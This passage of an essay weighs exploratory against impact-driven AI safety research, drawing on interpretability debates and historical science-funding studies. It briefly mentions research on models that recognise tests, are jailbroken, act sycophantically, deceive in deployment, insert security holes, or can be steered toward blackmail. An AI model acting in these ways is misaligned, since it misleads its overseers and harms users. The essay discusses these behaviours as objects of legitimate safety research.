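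The examples also conflate foreseeing a use for research with foreseeing its most important use. Another commenter on Segerie's post defended open-ended interpretability work by pointing out that the James Webb Space Telescope exists because watchmakers, gunsmiths and opticians long ago developed tools without caring about astronomy. But watchmakers could have told a funder exactly what watches were for, even though nobody had predicted the telescope. So a project can have a modest route to impact and still lead to something much bigger.

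Researchers with very ambitious goals can often state a use as well. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the attempt to understand neural networks fully, which DeepMind's team had just given up. One of his reasons is that understanding a mechanism helps researchers choose between explanations they struggle to tell apart. This use is general, and a commenter replied that the essay mostly covered debugging and asked what else full understanding would make possible.

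Segerie replied that Ngo's argument "proves too much" because it could be used to defend any research, including research that leads nowhere. He asked what kind of reasoning Ngo would prefer. He thought people could tell promising directions from unpromising ones only by looking at specific arguments about each, and that they also had to weigh the harms.

Ngo argued this way when a commenter suggested that anyone who wants to understand deep learning should work directly on mathematical theory, such as the neural tangent kernel, a simplified account of how very wide networks learn. Ngo answered that a theory of deep learning has to connect networks to the real world, and that he didn't think this kind of theory would help much with that step. He considered interpretability more promising because it had already uncovered fundamental phenomena, such as induction heads. He compared the two exploratory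 directions by what each had found and what each lacked, without tracing either to an averted catastrophe.

Segerie is right that choosing between research directions takes reasons, but the reasons don't have to amount to a full route to impact. In 2025 Ngo named two signs of the scientific work he wants more of: it could help people understand something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, researchers will know before they deploy a system. A funder could use these as criteria, but they would be hard to apply consistently. Almost any applicant can call a question fundamental, and reviewers would probably disagree about which questions are, as they do about the merits of medical proposals.

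### Whether safety needs a breakthrough

Rohin Shah challenged the premise that safety depends on great discoveries. He thinks nearly all progress in the world comes from the kind of work Ngo had called "marginalist". His examples in AI safety include reading a model's written reasoning, AI control, and the interpretability of models that reason at length before they answer. He thinks any of these could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure beforehand.

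Shah's view rests partly on how he expects success to depend on effort. In complicated situations, he expects the chance of success to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, where small improvements help a lot in the middle and very little at the ends. An improvement that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60% would raise it from 5% to only about 7%, or from 99% to 99.3%. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless therefore has a good reason to gamble on a breakthrough, while someone who thinks the odds are roughly even should take the small improvements.

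Shah had assumed that Ngo was very pessimistic and was surprised that he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Ngo distrusts small improvements because he isn't sure they make things better. He said that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. He is confused about whether evaluations, almost all governance work and training on people's ratings do good, do harm or make no difference. Shah replied that every part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that he expects the field as a whole to reduce risk substantially. He agreed that scientific work is less likely to do harm. Neither has a measurement that could show who is right.

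Ngo also regretted the word "marginalist", because it combined a complaint about people who no longer try to make models more aligned and aim for political results instead with a complaint about people who do try, but with engineering methods rather than scientific ones. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose scenarios Ngo had listed as an example, was surprised to be included, since he thinks of his work as forecasting and making ambitious plans to solve most of the problem.

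After these clarifications, Ngo's argument doesn't depend on the premise that everyone will die without a breakthrough, which he says he never held. It depends only on the weaker claim that breakthroughs would help a great deal. Another participant in the discussion accepted that they might, but added that people who pursue them might also "waste a ton of time". The two sides then disagree about how likely exploration is to produce breakthroughs, and whether it will do so in time. Newton had no deadline, but DeepMind's team gives most weight to the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five years.

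### What the demand does to researchers

Funders filter out exploratory work less than the objection suggests. None of the six organisations compared earlier requires a full route to impact, although Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual research. The UK did require impact statements, and some academics there wrote ones they didn't believe and carried on with their basic science. But this evidence comes from interviews about writing the statements, which could easily miss researchers who gave up on an idea because of the rule.

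Ngo's later claim is harder to check, because it concerns questions that researchers never ask. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* contains some evidence for it, even though the paper recommends theories of change. Christina Lu led a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. This gave them a measurable task, which was to test whether holding the model at a high value along that direction would make it harder to jailbreak and less sycophantic without making it less capable. DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a proxy task at the start.

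The team's experience with its own models suggests that having a goal can help exploratory research. It read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, which seemed promising because anything the model learned at that stage should show up there. The work was much less productive before the team had a North Star in mind. It then chose two tentative goals, to discover weird behaviour and to find out whether this stage of training causes models to recognise tests. It found some test recognition, as well as a model that appeared frustrated and wrote "My trust in reality is fading".

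Both stories are researchers' recollections of projects that produced something. Neither shows what the same people would have found by working the other way, so the evidence that goals narrow researchers' thinking is about as strong as the evidence that goals help.

### The value of a lost exploration

Whether the lost work is worth more than its replacement depends on a few numbers. Suppose an exploratory project costs 1 unit and has probability $p$ of opening up a new direction. The direction is worth $V$, but pursuing it costs a further $k$. The expected value of the project is

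$$p\,(V - k) - 1$$

If, for illustration, $p$ = 5%, $V$ = 100 and $k$ = 10, the exploratory project is worth 0.05 × (100 − 10) − 1 = 3.5. A project with a stated route to impact that also costs 1 and has a 30% chance of a gain of 10 is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The funder should therefore prefer the exploratory project, even though it fails 19 times out of 20.

If the chance of opening a new direction is 1% instead of 5%, the exploratory project is worth 0.01 × 90 − 1 = −0.1, and the funder would do better to keep the money. The two projects are equally good at a $p$ of about 3.3%. The whole dispute could therefore depend on whether exploration succeeds one time in 20 or one time in 100, which nobody can tell from a proposal.

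It is hard to tell from results whether exploratory projects have a 5% or a 1% chance of success. If a funder backs 20 of them, the chance that none succeeds is 36% if the true rate is 5%, and 82% if it is 1%. With 100 projects the two cases would usually look different, but only if someone could recognise a successful direction when it appeared. In AI safety that might take many years, because the value of a direction is a reduction in a risk that nobody can observe.

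The numbers for the stated route are uncertain too, since applicants choose which figures to present and have an incentive to be optimistic. If the chance of success were really 15%, the project would be worth 0.5 rather than 2, and exploration would be the better choice whenever $p$ was above about 1.7%. A funder who prefers an applicant claiming a 30% chance to one who admits not knowing may be rewarding confidence rather than a better project.

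The funder pays the further cost of 10 only if the exploration finds something. If the funder had to commit all 11 units at the start, the exploratory project would be worth 0.05 × 100 − 11 = −6. Exploration is a good bet in this example because somebody checks the results and stops the project if it found nothing.

DeepMind's team writes that it "might be true" that undirected research produces the largest successes, and that its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But it thinks curiosity-driven science already attracts more people than its value justifies, because many researchers like that kind of work best, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. For example, the first explorers might each have had a 5% chance of success, while the next one has 1% because others have already investigated the best puzzles. Ngo and the team could then both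 be right, since his claim is about the average explorer and theirs is about the next one.

The team has little evidence that curiosity-driven work is over-represented. It has the impression that most people in the field prefer curiosity to pragmatism, but says it is "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people are trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Arb Research estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability. A comparable figure for curiosity-driven work would be hard to produce, because the count would depend on how people choose their questions, which may change from month to month.

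Commenters raised a different problem with exploration, that curiosity helped create the danger. One asked whether the drive to uncover deep truths had also gotten humanity "into its current mess", since curiosity, rather than money or power, drove AI progress until perhaps the last few years. This commenter is also driven mainly by curiosity, and suspects that following some interests, such as an early one in cryptocurrency, may have done more harm than good. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues more generally that a deeper understanding of the world enables increasingly powerful technologies that can both improve and damage it.

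Ngo replied that the AI researchers of the first few decades were trying to understand cognition. In his view, the field put that aside when it turned to deep learning and to scores that were easier to measure, so the danger comes from giving up on curiosity. He admitted that such a story is easy to find after the fact. He suggested testing it by asking whether researchers had stayed away from deep learning because it gave them no insight into cognition. He suspected they had, but he hadn't checked.

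Even if Ngo is right about the history, understanding can speed up dangerous work. In the example, if the new direction also helps companies build more capable models, and this does harm worth 30, the exploratory project is worth 0.05 × (100 − 30 − 10) − 1 = 2, the same as the project with the stated route. If the direction does no such harm but has only a 50% chance of maturing before dangerous systems arrive, the exploratory project is worth 0.05 × (50 − 10) − 1 = 1. Projects with stated routes can also do harm or finish late, but their reviewers at least know what to look for.

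### Exploring in a robustly useful setting

Since no one can measure these probabilities, several people have looked for ways to keep some exploration without funding all of it. DeepMind's team recommends that curious researchers explore in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable from several points of view and resembles future systems in important ways. Examples are how reasoning models work, real cases of deception by deployed models, what a model learns during fine-tuning, and whether models have goals or beliefs. A researcher who learns something about reasoning models, for instance, might help explain why a model put security holes in important code, and she doesn't need to foresee this use.

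The team also prefers settings that few people have studied. It thinks it's much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs, because the easy discoveries about reasoning models haven't been made yet. In terms of the example, a researcher who chooses a new setting raises $p$ without predicting what she will find.

This advice works against people who study toy models, which are networks small enough to examine completely. The team's list of robustly useful settings excludes toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. It thinks researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't appear in larger systems. The team still allows this work but requires a more convincing North Star and proxy task, so these researchers have to explain more about how their work could lead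 to impact than other exploratory researchers do.

It is hard to estimate how much this rule would hinder exploratory research. Chaining forward is easiest on small models, since a student without much computing power can run hundreds of experiments on them. Researchers also learned a good deal about induction heads and superposition (the way a network stores more concepts than it has neurons), which Ngo calls fundamental, by studying very small models. On the other hand, Segerie criticized interpretability largely because findings from small models had not shown anyone how to make a large one safe.

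### Two-week limits and later proxy tasks

DeepMind's team lets an exploring researcher follow her curiosity for a fixed period without thinking about proxy tasks. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and accepts that slower experiments need longer. Every few days, the researcher should stop and ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, she should ideally talk to someone outside the project and try to find a proxy task for what she has learned. If she can't find one, she may extend the period once, with a new limit, and should then move on. The team also describes the limit less strictly, as a point at which researchers consciously decide to continue if they have ideas or see signs of progress.

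The effect of a two-week limit depends on whether researchers can learn anything useful in that time. Suppose the first two weeks account for a quarter of the exploratory project's cost. Suppose also that researchers see a promising sign in 60% of the projects that would eventually succeed and 20% of those that wouldn't, and continue only if they see one. The table compares the project's value with and without the limit. It also covers the case where early signs are uninformative, so researchers continue with 20% of projects whether or not they would succeed.

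| Chance that the full project succeeds | No limit | Limit, informative early signs | Limit, uninformative early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1% | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

If the signs are informative, the limit makes the poor bet slightly worthwhile. It lowers the value of the good bet from 3.5 to 2.3, but it reduces the average cost from 1 to about 0.4, so a funder could start more than twice as many projects with the same money. If the signs are uninformative, the limit stops most projects at random.

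Theorists often have nothing to show for a long time, whether or not their idea is good. A mathematician trying to define what makes something an agent, for example, may have no results after two weeks, or after a year. The team allows longer time limits where feedback is slow, as in designing new network architectures. But it is openly sceptical of long-term bets without milestones, and compares basic science of that kind to fumbling in the dark.

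The team accepts a proxy task that researchers find after exploration turns something up. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They found features that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing in question, and others that seemed to be active only when it didn't. They guessed that models represent whether they recognise a name. To test this, they used the features as steering vectors and could make the model invent answers about things it didn't know or reply "I don't know" to simple questions.

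A test that researchers choose after seeing their results is usually weak evidence, because they can keep looking until they find a test that their idea passes. The team thinks this one is convincing because the SAE search that found the features did not depend on whether the model refused to answer. The team also wants researchers to state the result in terms of behaviour. For example, a vector that makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence than a feature whose label mentions test recognition.

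Researchers can't always find a proxy task for testing ideas about systems that don't exist yet. A commenter proposed letting them continue if they can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is still worthwhile. The team called this reasonable but a high bar. This exception is useful because it lets theorists defend a project by argument, but they would have to convince reviewers who prefer experiments.

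### Lindsey's looser practice

Jack Lindsey's team of five works with fewer rules. They take an interesting question or a strange behaviour, try everything they can think of until they understand it, and often leave proxy tasks until the end. Their project on the assistant character took longer than two weeks to find anything, so its researchers would have needed an extension under a strict limit.

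DeepMind's team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at this kind of work and gives two reasons why the group can relax the rules. Its members work at an AI company, so they are among the first to study the internals of each new model and can see private data about its training, which makes them likely to find something interesting wherever they look. They also have very good judgement about which leads to follow. DeepMind's team doesn't expect either reason to apply to many of its readers.

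This gives freedom to people who have already used it well, but leaves out newcomers and most people outside the companies. The team often advises early-stage researchers to set a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days and change it if necessary. That may be good advice, but researchers probably learn to judge leads partly by following bad ones. If only established researchers may explore freely, it's unclear where future researchers like Lindsey will learn to do it.

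### Reserved money and several routes

A funder could set aside part of its budget for exploration instead of judging each exploratory project by a weaker version of the same standard. DeepMind's team comes close to this idea when it agrees that "some fraction of the field" should ideally follow pure curiosity, but it doesn't name a fraction.

Under the illustrative numbers, a funder has reason to reserve a share for exploration even when it looks less valuable on average. Suppose a funder thinks exploratory projects are equally likely to have a success rate of 5% or 1%. The average is 3%, so each project is worth 1.7 units, slightly less than the 2 from a stated route. A funder who always chose the higher expected value would never fund exploration and so would never learn which rate is right. Funding 100 exploratory projects means giving up an expected 30 units. If the funder then learns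 that the rate is 5%, each later project it moves to exploration gains an extra 1.5 units, so it recovers the 30 units after 20 projects. This works only if the funder records failures and can recognise a success within a reasonable time.

The funder also has to decide who gets the reserved money, which again raises Segerie's question about how to choose. If reviewers can't use the stated route, they will probably rely on the applicant's past work, and the money will go to people like Lindsey. For a researcher with neither a track record nor a stated route, reviewers would still have only the idea to judge.

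Nanda advises keeping several theories of impact in mind. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly suggests that exploratory researchers keep their one plausible story in mind as they work, because it helps them set priorities. Both suggestions are much easier for an applicant to follow than the seven-part route. Galileo might have met the team's standard by mentioning navigation, and errors in the details wouldn't have counted against him.

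The requirement favours research with many obvious uses. An interpretability researcher can take several theories of impact from Nanda's list in a few minutes. Researchers in agent foundations have a harder time, because they expect their results to change which plans look sensible and can't list those plans yet. *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* defends the early work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on these grounds. The institute planned to solve agent foundations before doing anything else, and success would have made it much less confused about strategy. The retrospective compares this effect to that of expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, which changed how many people think about decisions.

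A theorist can have a theory of impact that specifies a result but no user. She can name the confusion she hopes to remove and give an example of a decision that people now make badly because of it, but she can only guess when her work will be ready or which company will use it. A funder who wants to support her could ask only about the confusion and the decision, then ask again in a few years whether the confusion has been resolved.

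## Evidence from science funding on exploration and stated usefulness

Ngo defends open-ended research with the examples of Newton, Darwin and Galileo. Medical scientists in the US made the same kind of argument in the 1960s, when President Lyndon Johnson wanted to "zero in on the targets" in biomedical research. In *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974), Comroe and Dripps agreed with those scientists but thought the argument was too weak. They listed six such examples, including Röntgen's discovery of X-rays while studying the electrical nature of matter, but called them "for instances" that shouldn't be the basis of a national science policy. They wanted a systematic study of where useful advances come from. The US Defense Department had already tried this, and many scientists disliked the results.

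### Three attempts to trace useful work to its origins

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) is the final report of a Defense Department study that traced the origins of new science and technology in military systems. Teams of specialists compared 20 weapons and other systems, such as the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, with older systems for the same job, and looked for science and technology that the older ones had not used. They traced each advance back to "events", meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it, and documented 710 of them. They went back only to the end of the Second World War, and each team had about three months per system.

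Project Hindsight, a US Defense Department study, traced the research advances, or "events", that contributed to weapons systems. In 61% of the events, the researchers were trying to meet a specific weapons requirement. Basic research on an assigned problem was used in a weapon after about nine years, while some basic research that aimed only to expand knowledge took 20 years or more. In the project's 1967 count, 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science, and only 0.3% came from undirected science.

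The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES. It covers the histories of five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry). Some of the histories begin in the 1850s. About 70% of the events in them were "non-mission" research, in which people sought knowledge without special regard for its use. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

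Comroe and Dripps then studied advances in medicine. To avoid favouring basic research, they asked physicians and surgeons to choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945. They then worked out what people had to learn before each advance could happen. Open-heart surgery needed 25 bodies of knowledge. The surgeon John Gibbon worked for about 15 years on a machine to replace the heart and lungs during an operation. He had a clear goal throughout, but he started only in 1934, when pure heparin became available to stop the blood clotting. Heparin came out of basic research on clots. Comroe and Dripps traced another requirement, the electrocardiogram, to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752.

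According to Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, Comroe and Dripps, who published their totals in 1976, picked out 529 key articles and found that 41% had no clinical aim and 62% were basic research.

### How the counting rules shaped the answers

| | Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 military systems, compared with older ones | Five new civilian technologies | Ten medical advances |
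| Earliest work considered | 1945 | 1850s | 1752 in at least one case |
| What counted as undirected | Work outside any larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission | Work that sought knowledge without special regard for its use | Articles that mention no clinical interest |
| Share of events or articles | 0.3% | About 70% | 41% |

The time window explains part of the gap between Hindsight and TRACES. Twenty years before a typical TRACES innovation, researchers had done 70% of the non-mission work but only 38% of the mission-oriented work. If TRACES had counted only the last 20 years, then out of every 100 events it would have kept about 21 of the 70 non-mission ones and at least 19 of the other 30. The non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to about half.

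It would still have been far above 0.3%, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each team counted. Hindsight's teams compared each system with its predecessor, so they left out any knowledge that both systems used, such as Newton's laws. They also gave every event the same weight, so the invention of the transistor was one event out of 710, although many of the systems relied on transistor electronics. The definitions also differed, so research that a physicist did out of curiosity within an Army programme would probably have counted as directed in Hindsight and non-mission in TRACES.

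The sponsors also had interests in the outcome. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported that the National Science Foundation and the government's Office of Science and Technology raised concerns about a draft of Hindsight's first report, which called the contribution of recent undirected research very small. According to the version the Defense Department released, recent research had contributed most when it was "oriented".

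Comroe and Dripps's 62% depends on an unusual definition of basic research. They counted an article as basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, so a doctor who worked out how a drug lowered her patients' blood pressure would count. Since only 41% of the articles had no clinical aim, at least 21% were basic research by people who did have one. The other 59% are more relevant to whether useful researchers can state a use, because they mentioned a clinical interest somewhere in the article, not counting speculation at the end. Most of the key articles therefore came from people with at least some practical purpose in mind, although scientists have often cited this work in support of basic research.

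Grant and colleagues tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that it couldn't be repeated. One obstacle was deciding which knowledge was essential. Doctors already knew that giving steroids to women at risk of early labour helped the baby's lungs, but they adopted the treatment widely only after researchers pooled the earlier trials. The statistical method for pooling trials was therefore essential too, and it's hard to say where such a list should end. Grant and colleagues also couldn't find a way of choosing key articles that would give a second team the same results. In the original study, Comroe and Dripps chose an average of 6.7 key articles per topic, while their reviewers chose 8.4.

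Grant and colleagues used citations to trace the research behind five advances in newborn care. They started with recent papers on the advances, took the most cited 5% of the works those papers referred to, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers. Between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, after a delay of about 17 years. They warn against reading too much into these figures, and their method may miss obscure early work because it keeps only heavily cited papers.

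Like Ngo's examples, all three original projects leave out the failures. A share of events also means little without the corresponding share of funding. Hindsight's staff compared the two for universities, industry and military laboratories, and each group's share of events was within a few percentage points of its share of research funds. By that measure, university researchers were no worse value than the other two groups.

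### Howard Hughes investigators

Economists have since compared researchers under different funding rules, which avoids some of these problems. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit. HHMI chooses people rather than projects, appoints them for five years and usually renews them at least once. The first review is lenient about results, and anyone who loses the appointment gets two more years of support while they look for other funding. Researchers submit their five best papers for renewal, so their failures hardly count.

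The comparison group had standard NIH grants, which pay for a specific project with defined deliverables. NIH reviewers often want preliminary results before they approve a project, and renewal is much less forgiving.

HHMI picks scientists who are already very successful, so Azoulay and colleagues couldn't compare them with average grant holders. Instead, they used 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group in the ways that matter for selection, and compared how each group's output changed over time. According to MIT News, they also used a second comparison group of 92 scientists with a more generous NIH award for promising projects.

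Compared with the prize winners, their preferred estimates were that HHMI support led to:

- 39% more publications overall;
- 96% more papers among the 1% most cited;
- 35% more papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

The rise in flops is evidence that HHMI did not simply pick people who were about to become stars, because then their worst papers should have improved along with their best. HHMI scientists also took up newer topics, judging by the keywords on their papers, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

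The blog Nintil points out that the two groups were very different before the award. The 73 HHMI investigators already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners, on average, and by the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65. This comparison makes no statistical adjustments, so it doesn't refute the 96%. But the adjustments have to correct for a large initial gap, and they can account only for differences that the economists could observe. HHMI's interviewers may have noticed something about a candidate that isn't in any publication record.

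Even if HHMI's support caused the whole improvement, it's hard to say which part of the support was responsible. Besides freedom and time, HHMI investigators get more money, expert feedback, better trainees and prestige that may attract citations. Azoulay and colleagues can only partly separate these explanations. The difference in grant length may also be smaller than it looks. They describe the typical NIH grant as lasting three years, but Nintil finds that fewer than 10% of these grants are that short. The chance of renewal differs much more, at over 80% for HHMI and as low as 30% for NIH.

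### How reviewers treat novelty

Azoulay and colleagues begin with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. The third aimed to change chosen genes in mammalian cells, and they told him to drop it because they thought it was almost certain to fail. NIH gave him the money anyway, and he spent nearly all his effort on the third project. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared the Nobel prize for this work in 2007. This is another single example, but the reviewers objected to the project's low chance of success, not to a lack of any visible use.

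In an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals at a medical research university, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so choosing more specialised reviewers wouldn't obviously help. Because the assignment was random, these results don't depend on which reviewers got which proposals.

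A funder that judges novel work soon after publication may undervalue it. In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined research articles from 2001 across all fields, and treated a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the 1% most cited in the long run, but less likely to be highly cited in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Their citation counts varied more, so a funder that backs novel work should expect more failures as well.

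Hindsight's staff noticed a related pattern in a sample of important scientific contributions that came from outside the recognised experts. The researchers and their peers knew of each other's work but disagreed about whether the researchers' approach was any good. In each case the researcher who turned out to be right left the group and found new funding. The report concludes that every field needs several sources of funding.

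### Stated uses, short deadlines and cautious reviewers

A funder could harm research by requiring a stated use, judging results too soon, or relying on reviewers who avoid risk. People who object to theories of impact often blame them for harm that could come from any of the three. NIH's standard grants combine early judgement with cautious reviewers, so we can't tell from the HHMI study how much harm each does.

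The evidence against cautious reviewers is the strongest, because it comes from an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues. The slow recognition of novel papers and the results of HHMI's lenient first review are reasonable evidence against early judgement. Azoulay and colleagues also cite research on companies, which is helpful because a company's research has a commercial purpose. Start-ups were more innovative when their investors tolerated failure. Heads of corporate laboratories whose pay depended more on long-term results produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no difference. In these cases people did more original work when they had more time, even with an obvious goal.

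None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring a stated use. The HHMI comparison comes closest, but NIH asks applicants to plan specific experiments years ahead, which is different from asking them to state a use. A researcher can say that she wants to help release teams detect deception without knowing which experiment she'll run next spring. HHMI's candidates also submit a short research plan, so they don't have complete freedom.

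Hindsight's results suggest that a broad purpose and open-ended research can go together. Its staff singled out four sets of discoveries because so many weapons depended on them:

- information theory and the theory of filtering signals;
- inertial guidance;
- rocket engines and propellants;
- transistors and other miniature electronics.

Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding the design engineers back. Hindsight's staff also concluded that having a specific application in mind wasn't enough to predict whether the results would be used. They thought it mattered more that scientists knew which engineers needed the knowledge, and that engineers knew which scientists were working on the problem. This is a stronger reason for a theory of impact to name who would use the research than to name what it would produce.

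Even engineers with a definite goal couldn't foresee the research they would need. Developers of at least three of the weapons were assured before they began that the necessary science and technology already existed. For the Lance missile, about 41% of the events happened after development had started. AI safety researchers have far less clear goals than missile designers, so a detailed forecast in a grant application will probably be wrong about many of the steps needed.

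A requirement to state a use could still do harm indirectly by giving cautious reviewers one more thing to doubt. UK reviewers seem to have made little use of impact statements, which would limit both this harm and the benefit.

The bigger danger comes from measures that make a theory of impact hard to fake, such as dated predictions and promises to return the money. These would make a safety grant much more like a standard NIH grant, with deliverables set in advance and little tolerance for failure. If the HHMI results are right, funders should expect these conditions to make good researchers choose projects that are more likely to succeed. A funder could ask all applicants roughly how their research might be used, and reserve the strict conditions for those who claim to be building something specific.

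### How far the evidence transfers to AI safety

The delays between research and use in these studies are discouraging for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. Directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, the research behind newborn care took about 17, and most non-mission research in TRACES came more than 20 years before the innovation. If AI research moved at the speed of 1950s electronics, almost no undirected work started now would be ready within the two to five years that DeepMind's team plans for.

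AI research does seem to move faster. The first influential results from SAEs on language models came out in late 2023, and Anthropic's researchers were using SAEs to audit a model before release in 2025. But the field is so young that only the fast successes have had time to appear, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

A funder with a short deadline can't copy HHMI's time scale, since the first appointment alone lasts five years. It can copy other parts, such as letting researchers abandon a failing project without losing their income. This is relevant to DeepMind's advice to limit exploration to about two weeks. In a theoretical model by Manso, one of the economists behind the HHMI study, people explore more if they know that early failure won't end their support. Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which funding many projects and stopping the unpromising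 ones early produces the most breakthroughs. Nintil objects that this model assumes a fixed supply of projects, when researchers may never propose slow, ambitious ones if they expect an early cut.

The two models conflict less if the funder stops the project but keeps paying the researcher. An employee at Google DeepMind can drop an idea after two weeks and start another on the same salary. An independent researcher with a six-month grant for one idea may lose her income if the idea fails, so the same limit gives her a much stronger reason to choose an idea that is likely to work.

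The size of the field matters too. HHMI chooses from many biologists with strong track records, and only after they have had a major success without their mentors. Nintil and Azoulay both doubt that this model can expand far beyond elite scientists. AI safety has far fewer people with a long record of independent work, so a funder that copied HHMI would soon run out of obvious candidates and have to guess about newcomers. The 96% figure doesn't show how well those guesses would turn out.

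Cautious reviewers probably do more damage in a small field. Hindsight's dissenters could move and find another sponsor, but a safety researcher whose idea seems hopeless to the few funders in her area may have nowhere else to go. ARM Fund, for example, could easily reduce this problem by letting each manager approve one proposal a year without the others' agreement.

These studies are least useful for judging whether research does harm. Azoulay and colleagues count highly cited papers, and Hindsight's teams counted ideas that improved weapons, so both treat influential work as good work. In AI safety, a widely cited discovery might mainly help companies build more capable models, as Segerie says the discovery of induction heads did. If HHMI's rules nearly doubled the number of breakthroughs in AI safety without changing what people worked on, they would also nearly double the number of harmful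 ones. The overall effect would be good only if the average breakthrough reduced risk. Ngo expects mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations to do good, so for him the HHMI results are a reason to give researchers in those areas long, flexible support. Someone who shares Segerie's worries about capabilities would first want to know whether the research was more likely to reduce risk or to advance capabilities.
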